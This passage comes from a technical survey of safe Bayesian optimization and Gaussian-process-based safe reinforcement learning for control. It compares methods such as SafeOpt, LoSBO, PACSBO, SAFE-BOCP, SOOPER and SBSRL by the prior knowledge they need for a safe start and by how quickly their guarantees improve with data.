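|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| $B=2.5$ (too small) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| $B=10$ (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| $B=20$ (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The average for $B=2.5$ is below 1%, but that is not enough, because the guarantee should hold for every function that satisfies the assumptions, and an engineer's one plant may be the worst case.

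Choosing a very large $B$ is not a solution either, because it increases $\beta$, which widens the confidence band and can stop the algorithm from exploring. Suppose a safe setting scores 1 above the threshold, and the GP has prior mean at the threshold, signal variance 1, length scale 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1. If the algorithm uses the band alone, one measurement of that setting certifies others up to 0.46 away with $\beta=2$ and up to 0.17 away with $\beta=5$. With $\beta=10$, it does not certify even the measured setting, so the algorithm can only repeat its initial settings.

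Trial and error could find a suitable multiplier between these extremes, but each failed trial would be unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues therefore argue that there can be no tuning phase when safety must hold from the start. Reusing a multiplier that worked on other plants would not guarantee safety on a new one.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, restate the 2024 results for controller tuning and conclude that nobody can currently derive a reliable norm bound from what engineers usually know. Even a limit on the slope of $d$ is not enough to bound its norm. For example, a bumper spring that engages at a fixed position produces a force with a kink. The slope is bounded, but the function lies outside the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel, which contains only infinitely smooth functions.

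### Why a fitted kernel can be overconfident

Even a kernel fitted to data, rather than guessed, can give an unreliable safety bound. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) point out in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* that short and long length scales can fit a small data set almost equally well. Maximum likelihood selects one value, and the GP's error band does not account for uncertainty in that value. If the true length scale is shorter, the band is too narrow away from the data.

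The problem can arise with just two measurements, such as 0.5 at $z=0$ and 0.6 at $z=1$, with signal variance 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1. These values are about three times as likely under a length scale of 3 as under one of 0.3, so choosing between them by likelihood gives 3. The band of two standard deviations at $z=2$ is then ±0.47, whereas a length scale of 0.3 would make it ±2.

The preference for a length scale of 3 is weak evidence. If the true length scale is 0.3, the two measurements are practically independent, and they fall within 0.5 of each other more than a quarter of the time. Whenever they do, the likelihood favours 3. The same can happen with ten points in several dimensions, where most pairs are far apart.

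A length scale that is too long also undermines the norm bound. The function $\exp(-z^2/2)$ has norm 1 under a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1 and signal variance 1. With a length scale of 1.4, its norm is 1.9. At length scales of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ or more, the function is not in the RKHS, so no value of $B$ is valid. The problem is less severe with Matérn kernels, a family for rougher functions, because changing the length scale alters the norm but not which functions belong to the RKHS.

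A bound $B$ that was correct for the true kernel can still be too small for the fitted one. Fiedler and colleagues tested this by making the length scale of a Matérn kernel four times too long, and SafeOpt violated the safety threshold. The size of the effect is unclear because the reported rates are inconsistent. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function, which cannot have a lower rate than the average.

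### Allowing for a range of kernels

Capone, Lederer and Hirche use a range of plausible kernels instead of a single fitted one. They start with a *hyperprior*, a probability distribution over the hyperparameters, and update it with the data. From the result, they find lower and upper limits, $\ell'$ and $\ell''$, that contain the true length scale with probability $1-\delta$. They compute the band's standard deviation with the shorter length scale, $\ell'$, so the band widens quickly away from the data. They treat unknown signal and noise variances similarly.

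The proof is Bayesian. It assumes that the function is a draw from a GP and that its hyperparameters are a draw from the hyperprior. If the ordinary band fails with probability at most $\rho$ when the hyperparameters are correct, the wider band holds everywhere with probability at least $(1-\delta)(1-\rho)$. In one dimension its multiplier is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell''}{\ell'}}\left(\beta_{\max}+\frac{2\lVert y\rVert}{\sigma_n}\right),$$

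where $\beta_{\max}$ is the largest multiplier that any length scale in the range requires, $y$ contains the measurements and $\sigma_n$ is the noise standard deviation. This can be enormous. For ten measurements of size 1 with noise standard deviation 0.1, the second term in the brackets is 63, and a hundredfold range of length scales multiplies the total by ten.

Capone and colleagues set the scaling factor to 2 in their 2022 experiments, so the results test the wider standard deviation but not the theorem. With 50 training points from a house-price data set, the true value lay outside the band for 19% of test points, compared with 41% for an ordinary fitted GP. With 850 points from the Sarcos robot-arm data set, which has 21 input dimensions, the rates were 8% and 98%, respectively. After training on 10,000 Sarcos points, the ordinary GP's band still missed the true value for 97% of test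 points, so more data does not always remove overconfidence.

They also simulated 100 runs of a one-link robot arm from random starting states, with a controller whose GPs had ten training points. The new method achieved the required tracking error, but the ordinary GP did not. Neither did a fully Bayesian GP, which averages its predictions over the plausible hyperparameters.

### Replacing the norm with a slope limit

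Fiedler and colleagues remove the kernel from the safety argument altogether. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), needs a limit $L$ on how fast the score can change with the setting and a limit $E$ on the measurement error. If a trial at setting $x'$ returns the score $y$, the true score at another setting $x$ is at least

$$y-E-L\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

LoSBO treats $x$ as safe if this value is above the threshold. It uses the GP only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor kernel can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. Designers may also tune $\beta$ freely during operation. If $L$, $E$ and the initial safe settings are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

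In the same simulations as the table above, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%. But Fiedler and colleagues set its slope bound $L$ 10% above the steepest slope of each test function, which they calculated from the function itself. Nobody can do this for an unknown plant. In practice, they suggest getting $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating it from trials would be circular, because those trials must already be safe. LoSBO also lacks a proof that it will explore well, although it did in these tests.

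### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm bound but estimates it during tuning. The norm of the GP's mean function is computable but usually underestimates the true function's norm, because the true function may have bumps between the measurements. A finite set of measurements can rule out small norms but never large ones.

PACSBO tries to correct for this in two stages. First, a neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms estimates the true norm from the norm of the GP's mean and the density of the measurements. The algorithm then generates many random functions that agree with the data and compares the estimate with their average norm plus an allowance for sampling error. If the estimate is too low, it generates more functions and eventually raises the estimate by a safety factor.

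An estimate that passes the check is a valid upper bound with a chosen probability if the random functions' norms are, on average, at least as large as the real function's norm. Those norms depend on a range of coefficients that the designer chooses, so the designer is still partly guessing. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail if the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the range is too small. In an example with a true norm of 1, the check required an estimate of at least 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

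In a simulation with a true norm of 2, SafeOpt with $B=0.4$ tried unsafe settings. PACSBO started with similarly optimistic assumptions and stayed safe. It also tuned two parameters of a controller for a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, with no failures in 15 samples. The results are encouraging, but the tests were small, and the paper leaves a proof of the whole algorithm's safety to future work.

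### Sampling whole functions

In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) drop the norm bound. They describe the guarantees of PACSBO and a successor as averages over possible functions, not guarantees for every function. Their new method's guarantee is also an average, but the designer explicitly specifies the distribution of functions by choosing a set of basis functions and a probability distribution for their weights. The algorithm draws many random functions, adjusts each to agree with the measurements, and uses their highest and lowest values at each input as the band.

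If 19 random values and the unknown true value at a single input come independently from the same continuous distribution, the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It is the highest or lowest with probability 2/20, so the range of the 19 samples contains it with probability 90%. Covering a whole function takes more samples. For a grid of 1,000 inputs and at most a 10% chance of error, the standard theory required 21,338 sampled functions. A refined procedure, which counts how many of the sampled functions determine the band, needed 1,877 in total.

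The method can handle functions with jumps, which a squared-exponential kernel cannot represent. However, the adjusted functions generally do not follow the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. The proof assumes that the true function follows the adjusted distribution, which is hard to justify for a plant that nobody has measured.

The guarantee also covers each trial separately, and with a 10% chance of error per trial, it ensures nothing about a run of 20. On a real Furuta pendulum, the algorithm completed 20 trials without exceeding its angle limits. This is better than the guarantee ensures, but it is the result of a single sequence of trials.

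### Correcting the band after violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, avoid assumptions about the function by accepting some violations. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, guarantees that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the trials in a run are unsafe. It keeps a running number $v$ and updates it after every trial:

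$$v\leftarrow v+\eta\,(e-\alpha_0).$$

Here $e$ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\alpha_0$ is a target that the algorithm calculates from $\alpha$ and the length of the run. The multiplier $\beta$ rises with $v$ and becomes infinite when $v$ reaches 1. The algorithm then repeats settings from the initial safe set until $v$ falls below 1 again.

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation with a squared-exponential kernel whose length scale was three times too long. SafeOpt had the correct norm for the true kernel, but more than 30% of its trials were unsafe during a long early stretch. SAFE-BOCP stayed below its 30% target throughout. The true function, a weighted sum of nine or ten bumps, lies outside the misspecified kernel's RKHS, so no norm bound $B$ would have given SafeOpt a valid guarantee.

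The basic version requires exact feedback about whether each trial was safe. A second version handles noisy feedback by counting a trial as unsafe unless the measured value clears an extra margin, and its guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$. Both versions suit tasks where a violation is undesirable but tolerable, such as a recommendation that a user dislikes, but are poorly suited to a plant that one violation could destroy.

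### Which guarantees hold at the first step?

The table shows what each method relies on before there are any data and what the data change.

| Method | Basis of safety before any data | Effect of data |
|---|---|---|
| Known norm bound | The kernel and $B$, which give a band of $\pm B\sqrt{k(z,z)}$ | Narrow the band but do not correct $B$ |
| Range of kernels | The hyperprior | Narrow the range of hyperparameters |
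| LoSBO | The initial safe settings | Extend the safe set according to $L$ and $E$ |
| PACSBO | The initial safe settings and the range of random coefficients | Improve the estimate of the norm |
| Sampled functions | The assumed distribution of functions | Exclude functions that disagree with the data |
| SAFE-BOCP | The initial safe settings, if it uses only those | Raise $\beta$ after violations |

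Guarantees based on a known norm bound, a range of kernels or sampled functions can all hold at the first step, but only if the designer's assumptions are correct. A broad hyperprior best reflects uncertainty about an unknown kernel, but it may produce a band so wide that a filter has no acceptable action. PACSBO's estimate depends mostly on the designer's choice of random functions until there are enough measurements for it to reflect the real function.

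LoSBO's first trial is safe because it uses a setting already known to be safe. A slope limit alone gives no band for an unknown function, since it limits differences between values, not the values themselves, so a filter would also need at least one measurement. If it measured $d=0.2$ at one state, with $E=0.05$ and $L=1$, the band for $d$ at a distance of 0.1 would be 0.05 to 0.35.

SAFE-BOCP's guarantee covers the run as a whole, and its early trials can be the least protected. If $v$ starts at 0, so does $\beta$, and the algorithm uses the GP's mean with no safety margin until the first violation. In a run of 20 trials with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=2$, if the first trial is unsafe, the algorithm spends the other 19 on its initial safe settings. This meets the target, since only 5% of trials are unsafe. A controller that is already driving a plant might not be able to retreat to safe settings,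 because its next action starts from whatever state the violation left the plant in.

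## What must be known in advance for a safe start?

No controller can guarantee a safe first action if it knows nothing about the plant. Take two plants with the same drift but with motors that push in opposite directions:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.2+a_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+0.2-a_t.$$

The boundary is at 1 and the current state is 0.9. The first plant stays within the boundary only if the action is at most $-0.1$, and the second only if it is at least $0.1$. No action meets both conditions, and the controller cannot distinguish the two plants before the first measurement. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities of the two ranges add up to at most 1, so on at least one of the plants the first step is safe with probability at most 50%.

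This argument applies to every learning algorithm and every kind of model. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* also concludes, in general terms, that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the dynamics.

### Room to test

At $x=0.5$, the same controller could identify which plant it is controlling. An action of 0.1 leads to 0.8 on the first plant and 0.6 on the second, so one measurement with an error below 0.1 tells them apart. An action of size 0.2 in the right direction then cancels the drift. This procedure works from any state up to 0.7. A smaller test action allows a start closer to the boundary but requires a more accurate sensor. No action is safe on both plants from a state above 0.8.

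Acting more often also helps. If the controller acts ten times as often, each step moves the plant a tenth as far, and a test action of 0.1 at $x=0.9$ leads to 0.93 or 0.91. The measurement error must now be below 0.01.

The controller still needs a bound on how far the plant can move in one step. If the motor might be ten times as strong, the test at $x=0.5$ could move the plant to $x=1.7$. The 2025 method of Capone and colleagues can start without a dynamics model, but it too needs a known speed limit, and it must start some distance from the boundary.

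Designers need to know somewhere safe to start and some limit on how abruptly the plant's behaviour can change. Without that limit, a safe first step may be of little use, because the resulting measurement may reveal nothing about other states. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) give the example of a plant whose dynamics have jumps, so that a slight change in the policy can cause drastically different behaviour.

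### Parameter settings that already work

SafeOpt, which tunes a controller's parameters, starts from settings the designer knows to be safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to robots with several safety constraints, each of the form $g_i(a)\ge0$, where $a$ is now a parameter setting. The first trial uses one of the initial settings, so it is safe if the designer was right.

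Later trials extend the safe set using the GP's lower bounds and a slope limit $L$, as in the original SafeOpt, but a new setting must now pass the safety test for every constraint. If the norm bound and $L$ are correct, all trials are safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

In a test on a real quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, the algorithm tuned two gains of the position controller. The search range included gains that would certainly cause a crash. The initial gains kept the drone stable but performed poorly. In 30 trials of five seconds each, the algorithm found much better gains and never tried a setting below the safety threshold.

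Under the threshold, new gains should not perform much worse than the initial ones. The printed formula is stricter than this description because it requires a cost at least 5% below that of the initial gains, which would rule out the initial gains themselves. In another experiment, the team tuned a nonlinear controller with additional safety constraints. The algorithm again tried only safe settings, whereas an optimiser without the constraints eventually tried an unsafe one.

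Berkenkamp and colleagues chose the kernel before the quadrotor trials and did not refit it, to avoid the overconfidence of fitted kernels. They left out $L$ because a wrong value can make the search unsafe or too cautious. They also used a confidence band of two standard deviations. The quadrotor results are therefore good evidence for the practical method, but they do not test the theorem.

The method's main drawbacks are that every trial is a complete run, after which the robot must return to its starting conditions, and that the search works best with few parameters. The search also cannot cross a gap of unsafe settings to reach better ones on the other side. A neural network with random weights suits this method poorly because it has far more parameters and usually no setting known to be safe.

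### A policy that stabilises a small region

A designer may instead know a policy that brings the plant back to its goal from nearby states. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues start from such a policy and enlarge the region in which it works. They use a *Lyapunov function* $v$, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. The energy of a mechanical plant is a good candidate. If every step from the set where $v(x)\le c$ lowers $v$, the plant never leaves that set and eventually reaches the goal. Such a set is called a *region of attraction*.

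Since the true dynamics are unknown, the algorithm checks a grid of states with the GP's confidence band. At each grid point it requires

$$v\big(\mu(x,\pi(x))\big)+L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,\pi(x))\ <\ v(x)-L_\Delta\tau .$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted next state, and $\tau$ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. The constants $L_v$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how steeply $v$, the dynamics and the policy can change, respectively. The constant $L_\Delta=L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v$ accounts for states between grid points. If $L_v=1$, $L_f=1.1$, $L_\pi=1$ and $\tau=0.01$, then $L_\Delta\tau=0.032$.

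Close to the goal, $v(x)$ is smaller than 0.032, so the condition would require $v$ to be negative at the next state, which is impossible. More data cannot change this, so the designer must already know that the initial policy works in that area.

At the first step, the initial policy keeps the plant safe if the plant starts inside the known region. The controller may try a different action only if the upper bound on $v$ at the next state is at most $c$, and the current policy takes over at the edge of the region. If the GP has no data and the prior band is wide, few exploratory actions would pass this test, but the controller would still have a safe action.

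The experiment used a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The initial policy came from a nominal model with too low a mass and no friction, and it stabilised only a small region. After 50 measurements, a neural-network policy stabilised a larger region and performed much better, and the pendulum never fell during learning. With $\beta=2$, the confidence band held only pointwise.

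Because it uses a grid, this approach requires a lot of computation for plants with many state components. The exploration analysis also assumes that the controller can reach and measure any state in the region, which is impossible in many plants.

### A dataset designed for safety

Data collected before learning starts can take the place of a known policy. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2023) proposes a way to construct an offline dataset so that the GP trained on it best meets the safety requirements. It also gives a rule for designing a *safety index*, a function similar in role to a barrier function, so that a safe action always exists within the actuators' limits.

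If the GP is trained on such a dataset, the plant remains in the safe set with a stated probability, whichever RL policy proposes the actions. The policy can therefore be completely untrained at the first step, because the GP has already been trained. Zhao and colleagues report almost no safety violations in simulations of several control tasks.

The dataset has to cover actions as well as states, or the filter cannot predict what a correction will do. A full grid of measurements would be far too large for a plant such as a drone, so a designer would have to restrict the data to a small part of the state-action space.

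An offline dataset can make the start of learning safe without making the whole project safe, because someone also has to collect the data, including the dangerous measurements near the boundary. Collecting the data in a simulator removes that danger, but the GP then learns the simulator's dynamics, including its errors.

### A conservative policy to fall back on

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, starts with a policy that performs poorly but is safe. This *prior policy* can come from a simulator or from recorded data. Here, a policy is safe if, on average, the total cost of a run stays within a budget $d$.

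Before applying an action from the learned policy, SOOPER computes

$$\Phi=\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i c_i+\gamma^tQ(s_t,a_t).$$

The sum is the cost so far. $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the plant takes this action and the prior policy controls it from then on. If $\Phi<d$, the learned policy acts; otherwise, the prior policy does. Suppose the budget $d$ is 10, there is no discounting and the run has already cost 6. An action passes if its estimated future cost is 3, but not if it is 5.

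No cost has accumulated at the first step, so an action is allowed if the prior policy could take over immediately afterwards and stay within budget. An untrained policy is therefore acceptable, provided the prior policy is as safe as the designer believes. The proof requires the prior policy to satisfy the budget under every dynamics model that is plausible at the start. Its expected cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the best policy that satisfies the budget. The designer must know a norm bound and limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change.

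The theorem could be extremely cautious in practice. $Q$ includes a penalty on the model's standard deviation, with weight

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma_w},$$

where $n$ is the number of state components, $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost and the kernel's maximum value. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $n=1$, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, the weight is 3,960. Even if the prior policy costs nothing, the penalty uses up a budget of 10 unless the model's standard deviation averages less than about 0.000025. A GP would need around 16 million measurements at a single input to get that low. Until then the prior policy would make every decision. The experiments used a chosen weight and an ensemble of neural networks in place of a GP.

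Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those the prior policy was trained under. They used five random seeds per task and estimated each policy's cost from 128 runs. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. It also stayed within the budget on another simulated task, where it started with a prior policy trained on two million recorded steps.

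The SOOPER experiments also included a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while its controller acted 60 times a second. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and satisfied the cost constraint throughout learning. The constraint also held when the prior policy came from about ten minutes of recorded real driving (25,000 steps). The simulator-trained policy had collected those data, so even this version depended on an earlier policy that could drive the car.

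A safe fallback alone does not ensure that a policy will learn from a cold start. In one simulated task, the robot had to reach a goal half the size of the one used to train the prior policy. A policy learned from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes, whether the fallback was the prior policy or a hand-written braking rule. Initialising the learned policy with the prior policy solved this problem, but it meant starting with a policy that had already been trained.

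Other methods rely on simpler fallbacks. Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based shielding uses a linear backup controller. According to Wendl and colleagues, MASE, a 2023 method, needs an emergency-stop action that can effectively stop time in any state. A slow car comes close to having such an action, but a drone in flight does not.

### One policy that is safe for every plausible model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that at least one policy exists whose expected cost is below the budget by some margin $\Delta$ for every dynamics function in the prior band. The designer does not have to supply a policy, so the algorithm, SBSRL, has to find a safe one before the first episode.

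The method draws $M$ complete dynamics functions from the GP's prior and clips them to the confidence band. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet a slightly tightened cost limit under every clipped function. If one of these functions is close enough to the real dynamics, the policy is also safe on the plant. A second constraint makes the policy visit uncertain states if the method would otherwise learn too little.

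The proof needs many draws. A single draw lies within a distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere with probability at least

$$p=\exp\!\Big(-n\big(\tfrac12B^2+\varphi(\zeta)\big)\Big),$$

where $B$ is the norm bound and $\varphi(\zeta)$ is a positive number that grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. To get at least one such draw with probability 95%, the formula requires $M\ge\ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$. With four state components and $B=2$, that is more than 8,900 draws even if $\varphi$ were zero. With $B=3$ it is nearly 200 million.

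$\varphi$ can be large because $\zeta$ may have to be very small. For an episode of 100 steps with four state components, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 per step and $\Delta=10$, $\zeta$ must be below 0.00005. The paper says that the required number of draws can be large, but reports that far fewer were enough in its experiments.

Those experiments used 30 draws. With GP models, SBSRL learned to swing up a simulated pendulum and a simulated pole on a cart, with limits on the pendulum's angular velocity and the cart's position. In the main comparison, SBSRL drew a new random prediction at every time step, a shortcut that the theory does not cover. It satisfied the limits in every episode over five seeds, while a version that enforced the limits only on the GP's mean prediction violated them in both tasks. In a separate comparison, the version closest to the theory also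 had no violations, but a version that drew new functions after each episode exceeded the cart's limit of 1.5, with a largest excess that averaged 0.025 across the seeds.

The cart test began with an offline dataset to ensure a safe start, but the pendulum test did not need one. This may be because a pendulum hanging at rest has no angular velocity, so doing nothing is safe. The pendulum test is therefore the closest of these tests to a true cold start, but it is also an easy one.

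For larger problems, the authors replaced the GP with five neural networks, and the GP guarantees do not apply to this version. In 25 runs on each of five simulated tasks, it stayed within the cost budget in every episode. Each run began with a model trained on recorded data, and the policy that collected the data may have been unsafe.

They also ran SBSRL on a real race car, in a set-up similar to Wendl and colleagues'. A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 steps of driving data. SBSRL then learned for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. It improved the reward and kept the cost, measured as kinetic energy lost in collisions, within its budget of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used only the networks' average cost estimate had higher costs during training.

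### What each method requires

In the table, a dash means the method's safety argument does not require that item separately. "Reliable band" means the method assumes the GP's confidence band contains the true dynamics, without deriving this from a specific bound.

| Method | Nominal model | Barrier function | Backup controller or safe policy | Initial data | Norm or Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
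| RL-CBF | Yes | Yes | – | – | Reliable band |
| Capone and colleagues (2025) | – | Yes, with a margin | – | Ten points to fit the kernel in simulations | Norm bound and speed limit |
| Recovery-based shielding | – | – | Backup controller | – | Reliable band |
| SafeOpt for robots (Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2016) | – | – | Safe parameter settings | – | Norm bound, plus a Lipschitz bound in the full theory |
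| Stability-based learning (Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) | Yes | Lyapunov function instead | Policy that stabilises a small region | – | Both |
| Zhao and colleagues | – | Safety index instead | – | Dataset designed for safety | Reliable band |
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | If the prior policy comes from a simulator | – | Conservative prior policy | If the prior policy comes from recorded data | Both |
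| SBSRL | Yes, as the GP's prior mean | – | A policy that is safe for every plausible model must exist | Optional, to build the prior model | Norm bound |

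## How fast does safety improve as data accumulate?

The one-dimensional filter example can show how many measurements a safe start requires. The plant is $x_{t+1}=x_t+a_t+d$, with a safety boundary at 1. The current state is 0.8 and the true $d$ is 0.2, so the next state is $1+a$ and any positive action takes the plant out of the safe set. Actions of $-0.1$ or lower meet the barrier condition. The filter permits $a\le 0.1-\mu-2\sigma$.

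Suppose the GP receives $n$ measurements at $x=0.8$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and all of them happen to read 0.2. The GP formulas then reduce to

$$\mu=\frac{0.2\,n}{n+n_0},\qquad \sigma=\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{n+n_0}},\qquad n_0=\frac{0.01}{\sigma_f^2}.$$

The prior has the same effect as $n_0$ earlier measurements, all equal to zero. $n_0$ is 0.06 when the prior standard deviation $\sigma_f$ is 0.4, and 100 when $\sigma_f$ is 0.01. The table shows the largest action that the filter permits.

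| Measurements | Prior $\sigma_f=0.4$ | Prior $\sigma_f=0.1$ | Prior $\sigma_f=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-0.70$ (beyond the actuator's limit) | $-0.10$ | 0.08 |
| 1 | $-0.28$ | $-0.14$ | 0.08 |
| 10 | $-0.16$ | $-0.14$ | 0.06 |
| 100 | $-0.12$ | $-0.12$ | $-0.01$ |
| 1,000 | $-0.11$ | $-0.11$ | $-0.09$ |

With the cautious prior of 0.4, one measurement makes the filter feasible, and later measurements only make it less restrictive. With the overconfident prior of 0.01, the filter permits unsafe actions until it has 74 measurements. If an experimenter returned the plant to 0.8 after every step and the policy always took the largest permitted action, each of the first 74 steps would end outside the safe set.

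Meeting the barrier condition takes longer still, because the band must contain the true $d$. This happens once

$$n\ \ge\ n_0\left(\frac{d^2}{4\sigma_f^2}-1\right).$$

For small $\sigma_f$, the right-hand side grows like $1/\sigma_f^4$. Correcting a prior $\sigma_f$ of 0.07 takes 3 measurements, 0.05 takes 12, 0.02 takes 600 and 0.01 takes 9,900. Slight overconfidence can therefore be corrected with little data, but severe overconfidence takes far more data to correct than severe caution, and the controller commits violations in the meantime.

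Refitting the signal variance can shorten the delay. If ten measurements average 0.2, that average is six standard deviations from what a prior with standard deviation 0.01 predicts. With the noise variance held fixed, maximum likelihood gives a prior standard deviation of 0.197, and the filter permits only actions up to $-0.16$.

### Length scale and dimension

A moving plant rarely visits the same state twice, so a measurement is useful mostly at nearby states, and the length scale $\ell$ determines how near they must be. With a prior standard deviation of 0.4, one measurement narrows the band from ±0.80 to about ±0.41 or less at states within half a length scale. If $d$ is also 0.2 there, this is enough to make the filter feasible at $x=0.8$.

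To halve the band everywhere, the controller can divide the GP's input space into cubes with sides of $\ell/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of inputs, and measure at the centre of each. Every point is then within half a length scale of a measurement. The table shows the number of measurements when each input ranges from $-1$ to 1. The controller actually needs somewhat fewer, because neighbouring measurements together narrow the band more than one alone.

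| Inputs to the GP | Length scale 1 | Length scale 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 841 |
| 3 | 64 | 42,875 |
| 4 | 256 | 2,560,000 |

A GP model of a pendulum has three inputs if it includes the torque. Few controllers need as much data as the table lists, because a plant usually visits only part of its state space. But an overconfident GP with a short length scale would need another 74 measurements in each new neighbourhood.

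### What the theoretical rates measure

Repeated measurements at one input shrink the confidence band like $1/\sqrt n$. For a plant that moves, this rule is replaced by bounds that depend on the information gain. Two analyses from 2025 give such bounds. Both assume enough prior knowledge to keep the plant safe from the start and measure how long the controller takes to become good at something other than safety, so neither describes how quickly violations become rarer.

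The algorithm analysed in *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) gives up reward early on in order to explore. It starts from a set of policies, supplied by the designer, whose expected cost is within budget. In each episode of the first phase, it runs whichever policy should encounter the most model uncertainty, among those it can already certify as safe. As uncertainty falls, it can certify more policies. In the second phase, it maximises reward within this larger safe set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode, which is safety on average as defined earlier.

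The first phase must last $n$ episodes, where

$$\frac{n}{\gamma_n\beta_n^4}\ \ge\ \frac{(H+1)\,T^6C^4}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{k\,\sigma_0^2}{\log(1+\sigma_0^2/\sigma_n^2)}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps per episode, $H$ the number of times the safe set expands, $k$ the number of state components, $\sigma_0$ the prior standard deviation and $\gamma_n$ the maximal information gain. The constant $C$ is $1+\sqrt k$ times the largest of $\sigma_0$, the maximum reward and the maximum cost per step. The final policy's return is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best reachable through $H$ safe expansions. Like SafeOpt, the method cannot cross an unsafe gap to reach a better policy.

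Doubling the episode length multiplies the right-hand side by 64. With 100 steps, one state component, one expansion, $\sigma_0=1$, $\sigma_n=0.1$, rewards and costs of at most 1 and $\varepsilon=10$, the bound is about 70 billion episodes even if $\gamma_n\beta_n^4$ were only 1. As and colleagues used ten exploration episodes in their simulations of a pendulum and a cart-pole, and the controller incurred no safety cost. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty incurred costs but reached a higher reward. The bound therefore proves that learning finishes but is not useful for predicting when.

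*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) measures the accuracy of the model instead. The controller never resets the plant. It looks for a plan of $H$ steps that satisfies the constraints and ends in a known safe set under every dynamics function inside the band. Under at least one of those functions, the plan must also visit a state and action where the band is still wide. The controller then either gets a measurement there or, if the plant deviates from the predicted path, learns of an error in the model.

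The process stops when no such plan exists, after at most $n$ rounds, where $n$ is the largest number that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{\gamma_n\beta_n^2}\ \le\ \frac{8H}{\varepsilon_c^2\log(1+H/\sigma_n^2)}$$

and $\varepsilon_c$ is the band width that counts as accurate enough. With $H=20$, $\sigma_n=0.1$, $\varepsilon_c=0.1$ and $\gamma_n\beta_n^2=1$, the limit is about 2,100 rounds, or 42,000 steps. A tenfold smaller tolerance raises it a hundredfold, and the tolerance may have to be very small because errors grow along a plan. If the plant multiplies every deviation by 1.1 per step, a one-step error of 0.01 can become a deviation of 0.57 after 20 steps.

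Prajapat and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the data this learning problem requires. For the squared-exponential kernel, their method matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so no other way of choosing measurements could do much better in the worst case. Their guarantee holds for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided the designer knows an RKHS norm bound and a set of states within which a known controller keeps the plant under every plausible model. The version that also maximises reward assumes that the dynamics inside this set are already known to within $\varepsilon_c$, so it cannot be used from a complete cold start.

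The kind of data matters as well as the amount. On a simulated cart-pole with a sparse reward, As and colleagues compared exploration guided by model uncertainty with uniformly random actions. The random actions were unsafe at first and still produced a worse model. For tasks with camera images, they replaced the GP with neural networks and allowed 200,000 steps of initial data collection without penalising violations. They consider it impractical to ensure safety with a randomly initialised network and no other prior knowledge.

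### Shielding with a backup controller

Recovery-based shielding, the 2026 method of Goodall and Belardinelli, does have an early period in which safety improves. It relies on a linear backup controller,

$$\pi_{\text{backup}}(x)=u_{\text{eq}}-K(x-x_{\text{eq}}),$$

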